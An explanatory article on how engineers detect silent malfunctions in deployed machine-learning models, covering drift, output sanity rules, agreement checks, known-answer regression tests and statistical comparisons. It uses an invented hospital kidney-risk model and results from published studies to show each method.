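# Sanity checks and retraining on alternative data as ways to detect a malfunctioning AI model

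## What a malfunction is and why it can go unnoticed

A deployed model is a trained machine-learning model in real use, such as one that reads X-rays or scores loan applications. It can stop doing its job properly without crashing or producing an error message. Engineers have two kinds of methods for noticing this. A sanity check tests the model's outputs for signs that they cannot be right. Retraining on alternative data produces another model, whose answers engineers compare with those of the deployed model. Engineers use these methods in place of the obvious one, counting how often the model is right, because that count is often available too late or not at all.

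A hypothetical hospital uses a model to estimate each inpatient's risk of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. A doctor gets an alert when the estimate passes 20%. One input is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. The model learned from records in micromoles per litre, where a healthy adult might have a value of 80 and a patient with failing kidneys 350. Then a software update at the laboratory changes the unit to milligrams per decilitre, and the same two patients now have values of 0.9 and 4.0.

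Nothing crashes, because 4.0 is a valid number. But it is far lower than any value in the training records, where lower values meant healthier patients, so the model returns a risk of 2% for a patient whose kidneys are failing. The score looks as precise as usual, and the dashboard shows normal response times and no errors. The wards stop receiving alerts, and staff can easily mistake this for a quiet week.

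*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, calls this a silent failure, in which the system stays available and returns technically valid responses but the quality of those responses falls. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts 36 publicly documented incidents by how they were discovered and classes 19 as silent, meaning that people found out only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. This figure is rough because the sample is small, a single author assembled it, and it includes Britain's Post Office Horizon scandal, in which the faulty system was ordinary accounting software.

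A malfunction is behaviour of a deployed model that departs from the job it was built and approved to do, whatever the cause. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which concerns the reporting of serious incidents under the EU's AI law, uses a similar definition that covers any failure to perform as intended or to maintain the performance the provider stated in the technical documentation. The Commission's examples include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy, but a single misclassification proves little. *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (Ackerman, Barash and colleagues, 2022) points out that nobody expects a statistical model to be right every time, so a bug usually shows in its behaviour over many examples, not in one response. If the kidney model is documented as catching 85% of cases, one missed patient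 is within the specification, but missing half of the cases is a malfunction.

### Three causes

Poor outputs were the problem that practitioners reported most often with systems in use in *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025). They blamed drift, faulty data and edge cases that training had not covered. Malfunctions start in the software and data feeds around the model, in changes in the world that the data describe, or in the training itself.

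The hospital's new units are a fault in the data feed. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) lists common faults of this kind, including columns that an upstream owner renames or drops without notice and fields whose meaning changes at the source. A field that changes its meaning but keeps its name is more dangerous for a model than a dropped column, because it won't stop the program, as a dropped column often will. Real hospitals have had faults similar to the invented one. For example, *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* describes a slow fall in one blood test's results that was caused by a new laboratory code.

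Specialists also miss faults like these. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of models that predict deaths in intensive care, lists several in its own pipeline. Two laboratory variables were linked to the wrong source, and the code filled in missing values differently during training and afterwards. That mismatch alone accounted for a difference of 0.13 in AUROC on one outside dataset, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking of patients scores 1. None of the defects raised an error, and the researchers found each one by directly checking what the pipeline produced.

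Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives. If x is the input and y is the correct answer, the data follow a joint distribution P(x, y) = P(x)P(y|x). P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y|x) is how likely each answer is for a given input. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, count any change in P(x, y) over time as drift, so a change in either P(x) or P(y|x) qualifies.

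In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose that 10 in 100 patients under 70 develop kidney injury, and 30 in 100 older patients do. The hospital opens a geriatric ward, and the share of older patients rises from 20% to 50%. The overall rate of kidney injury rises from 14 to 20 in 100, but a given 75-year-old's risk stays the same.

In concept drift, P(y|x) changes. Leave the share of older patients at 20%, and let the hospital stop prescribing a drug that was hard on ageing kidneys, so that the rate among older patients falls from 30 to 15 in 100. A 75-year-old with exactly the same record now has half the risk, and a model that still returns 30% is wrong about the whole group. Dombrowski and colleagues give the pandemic as a medical example: after 2020, a patchy pattern on a chest X-ray that had once earned the label "bacterial pneumonia" might be COVID-19 instead.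 (Usage varies. Ackerman and colleagues, for instance, use "virtual drift" for a change in P(x) alone.)

A defect from training can go unnoticed until circumstances expose it. In shortcut learning, which Dombrowski and colleagues describe, a model relies on a feature that merely happened to accompany the right answer in the training data. For example, models for detecting a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in medical images have relied on the chest tube used to treat it. Such a model can do well on archived images of patients whom doctors had already diagnosed, but badly on new patients who have not yet been treated.

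Coding errors in training can have the same delayed effect. Bajaj describes one in TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models. One faulty line replaced a correction for each token (a word or piece of a word) with an average over the whole sequence. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, still fell as it should. No one noticed the bug until a contributor compared the code with another developer's published specification.

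These causes can leave the same traces. The hospital's new units shifted the creatinine values, which looks like drift in a statistical test even though the patients have not changed. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring methods, therefore separates natural drift, which comes from outside influences such as users or markets, from unnatural drift, which comes from broken data.

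### Drift without malfunction, and malfunction without drift

Ackerman and colleagues define drift as a change in the data, whether or not the model's performance also changes. Opening the geriatric ward causes drift in this sense, but a model that was right to return 10% for younger patients and 30% for older ones is still right afterwards, so it has not malfunctioned.

Now suppose that the model had few older patients to learn from, so that its decision to alert or not is wrong for 5 in 100 younger patients and 15 in 100 older ones. With 20% older patients, it is wrong for 7 in 100 overall. With 50%, it is wrong for 10 in 100. The shift in the data is the same, but here it lowers accuracy, and whether the loss amounts to a malfunction depends on what the hospital approved. An alarm that goes off at every change in the inputs would go off in both situations. The method in *Reliably Detecting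 Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) is meant to raise an alarm only for shifts that make the model worse.

A malfunction is easier to overlook when the model's inputs haven't changed. Suppose an engineer mistakenly restores last year's version of the kidney model from a backup. The patients, tests and units are the same as before, but the scores are worse. The chest-tube model may also fail on untreated patients from its first day, with no change in the mix of patients. A monitor that checks only for changes in the inputs will show nothing unusual in either case.

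### Why measuring accuracy often does not help

Ground truth is the correct answer used to judge an output, such as a confirmed diagnosis or the record of whether a borrower repaid. If ground truth were available for every output, noticing a malfunction would mostly mean counting errors. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports practitioners' views from three workshops held by the US standards institute NIST. It lists the lack of good ground truth among the barriers to checking whether a system still works as intended.

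The correct answers often arrive late. In the invented hospital the wait is fairly short, since kidney injury usually becomes apparent within days. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) examines a harder case, a mental-health classifier that handles 300 people a day. An alarm goes off when precision, the share of the model's positive calls that are correct, drops more than 5% below its starting level. If the correct answers arrive immediately, the alarm goes off soon after the decline begins. If they take months or years, as they do in mental health, it never goes off within the simulated period. With a one-year delay, the model would score about 110,000 people before the first correct answer arrived.

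For some cases, the true outcome is never known. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the example of loan approval, where a bank learns whether the applicants it accepted repay, but not whether those it turned down would have. If a malfunction leads the model to reject sound applicants, the bank gets no repayment data that would reveal the mistake.

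A model's predictions can also look wrong because doctors acted on them. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that a clinical system's recommendation may alter the outcome that follows. Suppose the kidney model raises an alert, the doctors give fluids and stop a harmful drug, and the injury never happens. The alert then counts as a false alarm, so the model appears less accurate the more injuries the doctors prevent.

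Even when ground truth can be obtained, producing it may take an expert's time, and using a substitute can save money. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, and software then compares them with the output of an imaging model. The extracted diagnoses can themselves be wrong, so a discrepancy may be due to an error by either the imaging model or the language model.

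Even when the correct answer is known for every case, an average can hide a failure, a problem that *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* also raises. If the kidney model's error rate rises from 7% to 50% at one clinic that supplies 3% of the patients, the overall rate rises only from 7% to about 8.3%, which could pass for ordinary variation. Many organisations may not monitor their models at all. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

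### The test oracle problem

Software testers encountered a more general form of this difficulty decades ago. They call a source of correct outputs a test oracle, and the test oracle problem is the lack of a procedure for determining the right output. An accountant can check a payroll program by working out the right figure by hand, but the kidney model has no such oracle. If it returns a risk of 12%, no laboratory test can establish that 12% was right and 15% wrong. Waiting to see whether the patient develops the injury does not settle the matter either, since both outcomes are compatible with 12%. The figure can only be checked on a large group of patients with similar scores, by seeing whether about 12 in 100 develop the injury. The problem is close to unavoidable in machine learning, because people tend to train models to answer questions for which there is no easy and reliable procedure.

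Testers who cannot specify the right output use weaker checks. A partial oracle specifies only some properties that the right output must have. A pseudo-oracle, which the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described in 1982, is a separately written program that takes the same input. A difference between the two programs' outputs may indicate a fault. Sanity checks and retraining on alternative data apply these two ideas to deployed models.

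A sanity check is a quick test that rules out certain clearly wrong outputs without proving the rest right. For example, someone who squares 738 and gets 54,464 has made a mistake, because 700 squared is already 490,000. The answer 544,645 would pass that test, though it is off by one. For a deployed model, the check compares outputs with something people already know: a limit that no right answer can cross, a settled answer to a test case, or the relation that should hold between the model's outputs for related inputs. If the kidney model normally raises 30 alerts a day among 400 patients, a day with none is reason to investigate.

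Retraining on alternative data means training a comparison model on data that differ from the original training data in some chosen way, then giving both models the same inputs and looking at where their answers differ. The alternative data may be newer, come from another source, carry labels supplied by the deployed model, or contain deliberate alterations. For example, a neighbouring hospital may always have recorded creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. A model trained on its old records would return a high risk for the patient with a value of 4.0, while the deployed model returns 2%. This disagreement reveals a possible problem even if the patient's outcome is unknown. However, it does not establish which model is at fault, and two sound models will also differ on some inputs by chance, so the method's false alarm rate must be weighed against its power to detect real malfunctions.

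### Detection, diagnosis and repair

In the hospital's case, detection means noticing that the alerts have stopped, diagnosis means tracing the problem to the laboratory's update, and repair means converting the units back. A measure that is good for one may be useless for the others. A count of daily alerts would reveal the hospital's problem within a day or so, but it wouldn't show that creatinine was involved.

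Diagnosis seems to be the hardest of the three. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 31 sources mention the difficulty of locating a fault among the parts of a system, more than mention any other challenge. The reviewers also found that tools have largely automated detection, while investigation and response still depend heavily on people. According to *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines*, diagnosis is hard because the symptom usually appears several steps downstream of its cause. In the hospital, for example, a problem that starts in the laboratory shows up on the wards.

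Retraining a deployed model on recent data without first diagnosing the fault can cause a new failure. With enough cases since the update, the kidney model would learn that 4.0 is a bad sign, and the alerts would come back. But if the laboratory then noticed the wrong units and restored the old ones, a healthy patient's value would jump from 0.9 to 80, and the ward would receive many false alerts. A team that knows the cause can choose a smaller remedy. *From compute to care* describes developers who rescaled the values in code when their hospital adopted a new version of a heart test. Repairing too early can also destroy evidence. When the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, a provider investigating a serious incident will have to inform the authorities before making any change to the system that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

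## Rules that a model's outputs must not break

An output rule is a sanity check written as code that flags impossible or implausible outputs. In the invented hospital, an engineer might write a rule that flags patients who have passed almost no urine for twelve hours but whose estimated risk of kidney injury is below 5%. Doctors treat such a drop in urine as a sign of kidney injury in itself, so the estimate is almost certainly wrong. The rule could have exposed the wrong creatinine units as soon as one such patient was on the ward, without a confirmed diagnosis or any knowledge of the model's inner workings.

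Since the 1940s, programmers have used assertions, which are statements that must hold if a program is working properly. A typical one reports an error if a list that should have entries is empty. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to trained models in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*. Their model assertion is a function that takes recent inputs and outputs from one or more models and returns a severity score. Zero means that the assertion abstains, and a higher number means a worse violation. The simplest assertions return only 0 or 1. The score only ranks cases and is not a probability. The ranking lets people with limited time look at the worst cases first.

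### What a flag sets off

The mildest response to a flag is a log entry, which lets engineers count violations and notice when they become more common. A stronger one is a fallback, which takes over from the model. Stanford DAWN's *Model Assertions as a Tool for Quality Assurance and Improving ML Models*, a blog post on the same research, gives the example of returning control to a human operator. Kang and colleagues also mention shutting down a car's autopilot. According to Naveed and colleagues, production systems use guardrails that block, mask or repair unacceptable outputs. Practitioners in *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* also listed backup systems and circuit breakers, which cut off a failing component.

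A rule can also constrain the application that uses the model. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* describes rules for self-driving cars that make speed depend on rainfall, in case the camera model is used in conditions not covered in its training.

Some fallbacks repair the output automatically. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video, carries an object forward into the next frame when the detector briefly loses it. It does this only if the last real detection had a confidence of at least 0.5, and at most twice in a row. Without the second limit, the system could keep reporting a car that had driven away. Counting these repairs can help engineers notice when a detector is getting worse, which the fallback can otherwise hide.

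The right response to a flag depends on how much harm a false one would do. A needless log entry wastes a minute of someone's time, but a car that hands over control at a busy junction for no reason creates a new danger. A rule whose flags are right nine times in ten may therefore be reliable enough to trigger a log entry but not a shutdown.

### Four kinds of rule

The easiest rules to write are limits on range and format. For example, a risk must lie between 0 and 100%, and an outline of an organ must contain at least one pixel. Even these simple rules can be useful. *Anatomy-Weighted CTDIvol from Routine CT Metadata* (Yamamoto, 2026) used a published model to outline organs on 40 abdominal CT scans. In four scans, a wrongly encoded number in the file made the software treat the whole image as air, and the only sign of the error was that the model returned empty outlines.

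Other rules draw on physics or medicine. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a trained weather model called AIFS. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier version often forecast negative rainfall. It also frequently forecast more convective rain, which rising warm air produces, than total rain in the same place, even though the total includes convective rain. Yamamoto's anatomical rules required the left kidney to lie on the patient's left, each adrenal gland to lie above its kidney, and each organ's estimated mass to fall within a range around a standard reference value. The left-right rule guards against mirrored scans, in which every organ still has a normal size and density.

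Stability rules compare outputs over time. European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a doctor diagnoses atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. If a model's classification changes from normal to fibrillation and back within 30 seconds, something is probably wrong. Such a rule cannot be applied to the first output, because there is no earlier output to compare it with. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested models that control robots. Its stability check was unavailable at the first step and became a fair predictor of failure (AUROC between 0.70 and 0.79) only around the twelfth, when little time remained to intervene.

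Agreement rules compare two sensors or two models. A self-driving car may have one model that finds vehicles in camera images and another that finds them in the readings of a laser scanner, or lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected pulses of light. After projecting the scanner's three-dimensional boxes onto the camera image, a rule adapted from the one in Kang and colleagues counts the boxes that have no match:

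```
function sensor_disagreement(laser_boxes, camera_boxes):
    score = 0
    for each box in laser_boxes:
        if box overlaps no box in camera_boxes:
            score = score + 1
    return score
```

A score of 2 means that the scanner's model found two vehicles where the camera's model found none. At least one model is wrong about each vehicle, but the rule does not show which. A vehicle that only the camera's model found adds nothing to the score, so a full check needs a second loop with the roles reversed. A vehicle that both models miss also adds nothing.

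### How often the flags are right

Kang and colleagues tried six rules on four tasks: analysing faces in TV news, detecting vehicles in street video, detecting vehicles from a self-driving car, and classifying heart rhythms. For each rule, they drew 50 flagged cases at random and checked by hand whether the model had made an error.

| Task | What the rule flags | Lines of code | Model errors among 50 flags |
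|---|---|---|---|
| TV news | A face whose identity, gender or hair colour changes within a scene | 39 | 50 |
| Heart rhythm | A classification that changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 50 | 50 |
| Street video | A vehicle that vanishes and reappears | 60 | 48 |
| Street video | A vehicle that appears only briefly | 35 | 44 |
| Street video and driving | Three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily | 28 | 50 |
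| Driving | Camera and laser scanner that disagree | 28 | 49 |

Between 88 and 100% of each rule's flags were therefore correct, and no rule was longer than 60 lines of code. For the rule with the lowest figure, the six remaining flags came from mistakes in the code that matches a vehicle from one frame to the next, so they also pointed to a fault somewhere in the system.

The rules also found errors that the model made with high confidence. In the street video, some of the wrong boxes had higher confidence than about 94% of all boxes. A team that reviewed only low-confidence outputs, a common way to save effort, would not have checked them.

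Kang and colleagues did not measure recall, the share of all the models' errors that the rules caught. Recall matters because a rule whose flags are all correct can still miss nearly all the errors. For example, if a detector makes 1,000 errors and a rule flags 50 outputs, all of them wrong, the rule has missed 950 errors.

Recall also determines how reassuring an absence of flags is. If a rule catches each error with a probability of 80%, 20 independent errors will almost never all go unflagged. At 5%, this will happen 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). A rule with low recall can still reveal a malfunction, since a tenfold rise in errors should bring a tenfold rise in flags, but only if the new errors are of the kind that the rule covers.

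Kang and colleagues came closest to measuring recall when they tested a rule on human labels. A commercial labelling company drew 469 boxes on frames from the street video and gave 32 of them the wrong class. The rule, which required the same object to keep the same label from frame to frame, caught four of the 32 errors, or 12.5%. It cannot detect a consistent error, such as labelling a truck as a car in every frame.

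A follow-up paper, *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, suggests that the rules missed many model errors too. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) found that hand-written rules were hard to specify for complex systems. Their alternative learns the usual range of quantities such as a vehicle's volume and speed from existing labelled data, and ranks new detections by how unusual they are. They first removed every error that three of the older rules had found in a set of driving scenes. Of the ten most suspicious detections left in each scene, 82% on average were real errors, some with a model confidence as high as 95%. In a separate test on human labels, the method found 18 of the 24 missing objects that experts identified in an exhaustive search of one 15-second scene.

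### Confidence and shape in dental X-rays

In *Beyond Ground Truth*, Mim (2026) tested whether a model's own confidence could replace rules of this kind. The model produces a mask, which marks the pixels of a dental X-ray that belong to teeth. The Dice score measures how well this mask matches an expert's. It is twice the area the two masks share divided by the sum of their areas, so it runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The model averaged 0.70 on 500 test X-rays. Mim counted masks that scored below 0.70 as poor, and 187 did.

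The model's confidence was worse than chance at identifying the poor masks, with an AUROC of 0.43 (chance is 0.5). One nearly empty mask had a confidence of 99.96%. This happens because the model assigns each pixel a probability of being tooth. When it finds almost no tooth, nearly all of these probabilities are close to zero, which counts as high confidence.

Mim's alternative score combines confidence with three checks on the mask: how sharp its edges are, whether it forms connected pieces or scattered fragments, and whether its area is anatomically realistic. The score weights confidence and sharpness at 40% each and connectedness at 20%, then multiplies the total by a penalty for unrealistic area. Its AUROC was 0.84, and stayed between 0.82 and 0.84 when Mim varied the cut-off for a poor mask from 0.60 to 0.80.

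The improvement is large, but Mim does not report how much shape, area and sharpness each contributed. The test also used a single dataset and a model that Mim had deliberately left mediocre, so there were many bad masks to find. A better model would make fewer gross errors, and its remaining subtle errors would probably be harder to detect.

Empty masks may also make the result look better than it is. Gupta and Singla (2026), in *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation*, measured this effect in a different check. They compared the masks of a model that outlines growths in the bowel with those of a second model, using the Dice score to measure agreement. On 1,223 images from outside the training data, low agreement identified failures with an AUROC of 0.96. When they excluded images in which either mask was empty, the AUROC fell to 0.88.

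### Other tests of rules at run time

For an agreement rule to work well, the second model has to reach its answer independently. Gupta and Singla got an AUROC of 0.92 with a second model that had the same design as the first but was trained from a different random start. The AUROC dropped to 0.86 with a model of a very different design, which needed a hint about where to look and got it from the first model's answer. Even separately trained models can share errors, and an agreement rule can't detect those.

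Disagreement among versions of a model can detect failures better than a simple rule about output size. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) describes a model that outlines anatomical structures in scans. Disagreement among five versions of the model, trained on different portions of the data, identified failed outlines with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.77 to 0.85 for a rule that treated smaller outlines as more likely to have failed.

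*Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) checks a model's outputs against physics instead of a second model. A car's radar model estimates another vehicle's position, size and direction. The software calculates the radar echo that vehicle should produce, including the signal from its turning wheels, and compares it with the real echo. If the two match poorly, the software corrects the estimated direction. On 1,192 real radar frames, this made the estimated direction about 19% more accurate. The method depends on a good physical account of how the outputs relate to the measurements, which engineers have for radar but not for a patient's risk of kidney injury.

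High figures can also mislead when failure is common. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) evaluates rules that stop an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, when it goes round in circles or stays in the same state for five steps. On one set of programming tasks, 86% of the runs that the rules stopped were failures, and the rules caught 96% of all failures. But the lift was only 1.02, which means that stopping runs at random would have been right almost as often, because most of the runs failed anyway. The best lift on any of the four sets of tasks was 1.27. The perfect score for TV news in Kang and colleagues may owe something to the same effect, since the footage came from segments already known to be problematic. (Rules for generated text face further difficulties, because a wrong sentence can have a perfectly valid form.)

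### Where rules fail

A rule cannot flag an error that looks normal. Yamamoto points out that a boundary drawn a few millimetres too far out all the way round would leave an organ's side, position and mass within their limits. In *Association between preoperative MRI radiomic features and methylation-defined phenotypes*, a study of pituitary tumours, all 74 tumour outlines passed automated rules on size and format. But the outlining model failed on two of 20 test tumours that experts had outlined by hand. At that rate, about seven of the 74 outlines would be failures, though 20 cases are too few for a firm estimate. *Pipeline evaluation of a state-of-the-art AI algorithm* examined software that searches brain scans for a malformation that can cause epilepsy, and traced 25 of its errors to faulty outlines from an earlier step. Automated quality control removed only five of them.

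Missing outputs are especially hard to judge. *TRIM* (2026) notes that an object detector that misses a pedestrian may produce no candidate box, which leaves nothing to test. The five models in *IMPACT-Seg* had the same weakness. Structures that the system missed entirely, 75 in one version and 88 in another, remained undetectable despite the good overall figures. A rule can catch a missing output only if other evidence shows that one should exist, such as a second sensor's reading or the knowledge that nearly every patient has a spleen.

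Rules can also flag correct outputs when a patient's anatomy is unusual. Yamamoto's rules raised 28 flags on 14 of the 40 scans, and only one led to a known failure, a left kidney with an estimated mass of 4.3 grams. The most extreme flag for a high mass was on a spleen 4.5 times the reference mass, but the model had correctly outlined a cancer patient's enlarged spleen. In *miniMORPH*, Casella, Leknes and colleagues (2026) checked brain scans of infants and flagged any region whose volume was more than two standard deviations from the average for the age group. Many infants with unusually large ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, turned out to have correct outlines.

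Exempting patients with unusual anatomy would not solve this, because unusual anatomy also causes real failures. *Deep Learning for Analysis of Bone Marrow Adiposity* lists severe scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine, as a cause of such failures. Casella and colleagues had people inspect each flagged scan and excluded only clear failures. A rule that automatically blocked outputs would withhold results from patients with rare or advanced disease, who may need them most.

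Rules also go out of date as the world changes, and so can ranges learned from past data. If the invented hospital flags any day with more than 45 kidney alerts, opening the geriatric ward could trigger the rule even though the model is working well. Ordinary software can have the same problem. When the price of a US oil contract fell below zero in April 2020, customers of the broker Interactive Brokers could neither see the negative price nor place limit orders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Interactive Brokers Fined $1.75 Million for Lapses When Oil Fell* (2021). The US futures regulator, the CFTC (2021), found that the broker had not prepared its trading system to receive negative prices and ordered it to pay customers $82.57 million in restitution.

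A rule stops being an independent test once engineers build it into the model. ECMWF added a final layer to AIFS that turns negative rainfall into zero and calculates convective rain as a fraction of total rain. The rain forecasts improved substantially, but a check for negative rain can no longer detect a bad forecast. ECMWF put this version into service in February 2025 and replaced it in August to correct a problem with its rain forecasts. Checking the numbers before the final layer would not restore the old test, because the model can now use negative values there to represent dry weather. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) extends such limits to waves, sea ice and the temperature and salinity of the sea surface.

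Retraining on flagged cases weakens a rule more gradually. Kang and colleagues retrained their street-video model on frames in which vehicles had vanished and reappeared, using automatic corrections as labels. Its score on a standard measure of detection accuracy rose from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100. They knew the model had improved because they tested it against correct answers. Without those answers, a drop in flags could also mean that the model had learned to draw steady boxes in the wrong places. A team can reduce this risk by training on some rules and keeping others only for monitoring.

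## Tests with known answers and tests of consistency

A known-answer test is a fixed set of inputs with known correct answers that engineers run repeatedly on the deployed model. It can catch wrong answers that look normal, which an output rule cannot. The invented hospital could take the records of 200 former patients, knowing which of them developed acute kidney injury, and run them through the model every Monday. If the model was right about 180 of them last week and 150 this week, something other than the patients' records has changed.

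### Setting up a known-answer test

*Integrating natural language processing into radiation oncology*, a guide for cancer clinics, suggests drawing the test cases from the data the clinic used to approve the model, provided they resemble routine work. The clinic then already has a baseline. But a set that mirrors routine work contains few patients from small groups. If one clinic supplies 3% of a hospital's patients, a set of 200 would include about six of them, so the hospital may want to add more patients from that clinic and score them separately.

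The engineers then keep the records, the correct answers and the scoring code unchanged, because a change in any of them can look like a change in the model. It also helps to store the model's answer to each case, not only the total score.

Running the tests weekly or monthly catches unexpected faults. The guide also recommends running them after downtime or a hardware change. *Quality Management for Radiation Oncology In-House Software Products* recommends running them after changes to the platform, the network or clinical procedures too, even if the software itself is unchanged.

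The test cases must take the same path as real requests. Suppose the hospital saved its 200 records with creatinine in micromoles per litre and loads them straight into the model. The day after the laboratory switched to milligrams per decilitre, the test would return its usual score while the wards got no alerts. To catch this fault, the test has to start in the laboratory, where staff could measure a control sample with a known creatinine level and send the result through the ordinary feed under a test patient's name.

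The model's settings can also affect what a test detects. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small language model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, then asked it questions that each had a designated acceptable answer. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model answered like one trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A company that tests with reasoning on but turns it off in use to save money could miss this decline.

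### An upgrade at a cancer centre

In June 2025, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston upgraded RayStation, its radiotherapy planning software, which includes models that outline organs on CT scans. Barati, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model*, reran 75 earlier cases and compared the old and new outlines with ones that doctors had approved. The outlines of most organs changed little. The jawbone's average Dice score, which measures overlap with the approved outlines, rose from 0.87 to 0.89, although it was not among the eight organs whose models the vendor had updated. This is a reason to test every output after an upgrade, not just those listed in the release notes.

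The score for the spinal cord fell, partly because the labels didn't match. The hospital's doctors label an outline of the spinal canal, the bony channel around the cord, as "spinal cord", so the test compared two different structures. But the new version also made a real error in one chest patient, where it drew the canal along the chest wall. Even a score of zero for that patient would lower an average over 18 patients by only about 0.05, so someone had to look at the individual cases to find the error.

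### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the kidney model makes the right decision about an alert for 90% of patients. Its accuracy on a random sample of patients will be slightly different. The typical difference is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of cases. This is √(0.9 × 0.1/50), or 4.2 percentage points, for 50 cases and 2.1 points for 200.

A fall from 90% to 85% is therefore 1.2 standard errors with 50 cases and 2.4 with 200. A healthy model would score that low by chance about one time in eight with 50 cases, but only once or twice in a hundred with 200.

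The smaller set also misses more real faults. If the hospital sets its threshold so that the test raises a false alarm in one run out of 20 when the model is healthy, and accuracy then falls to 85%, a test with 50 cases will raise the alarm about a third of the time, and one with 200 cases about 70% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Ten records from one patient provide less evidence than one record from each of ten patients, because the model tends to get all of one patient's records right or all of them wrong. Kaplan's test had the same problem, with 30 questions in six wordings each, so Kaplan treated the question rather than the wording as the independent unit.

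### Comparing the same cases before and after

The standard error above describes what happens when the hospital draws new patients for each test. With a frozen set, the same easy and difficult patients appear every time, so much of the luck of the draw cancels out. A test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947 takes advantage of this by looking only at the cases whose result changed. Suppose the kidney model got 180 of 200 cases right before a software update and 170 afterwards:

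| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 168 | 12 |
| Wrong before | 2 | 18 |

The 168 cases that the model got right both before and after the update, and the 18 that it got wrong both times, don't help determine which version is better. In the other 14 cases, the model went from right to wrong 12 times and from wrong to right twice. If the update made no difference to accuracy, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 12 or more heads in 14 tosses is 0.6%, so the model has probably got worse.

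If we treat the two scores as coming from different patients, both have a sampling error, and the standard error of the difference is 3.3 points. Chance would then produce a five-point fall about 6 or 7% of the time, so the same results are much weaker evidence.

The gain depends on how many answers change. If 25 cases had gone from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, the score would still have fallen from 180 to 170. But if changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of at least 25 of the 40 being from right to wrong would be about 8%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, also recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing overall scores.

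In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used a one-sided version of McNemar's test on language models that engineers had modified to run more efficiently. Storing part of one model's working memory at lower precision cut its accuracy by 0.8 points on about 25,000 questions, a drop that chance would produce less than once in 50,000 times. In a larger model, the same change lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on about 20,000 questions. They count this as a detection too, but the evidence is weaker, because chance would produce such a drop 2.5% of the time and they tested many models.

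Their test also exposed an apparent software bug. A compressed version of the larger model scored 18%, while the original scored 57%. The drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the compressed model in a different program, which suggests the bug was in the first program.

Some of a model's answers can change even when nothing is wrong with it. Kübler and colleagues ran an unchanged model twice with the same command, and 1.3% of its scores flipped between right and wrong. Changes to the hardware or software setup that should have made no difference flipped up to 2.8%. These flips happen because rounding in the model's calculations can vary from run to run. A high number of flips isn't enough to show that a model is malfunctioning. One modified model flipped 8.7% of its scores with no significant loss of accuracy, while another flipped 9.0% and clearly got worse.

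An engineer can first measure this noise by comparing the model with itself, which Kaplan calls a null test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in a language model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Asking each question several times and averaging the results can therefore reveal much smaller changes.

Since only changed results count, a team can also save money by dropping cases whose results never change. Kübler and colleagues ran one model ten times with added randomness on 12,032 questions, and the results for 5,604 of them never changed. Removing those questions cut the test roughly in half, but it still included 86 to 89% of the changed results in two modified models. The shorter test works well for detecting changes, but its score doesn't represent the model's accuracy in normal use.

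### Testing without known answers

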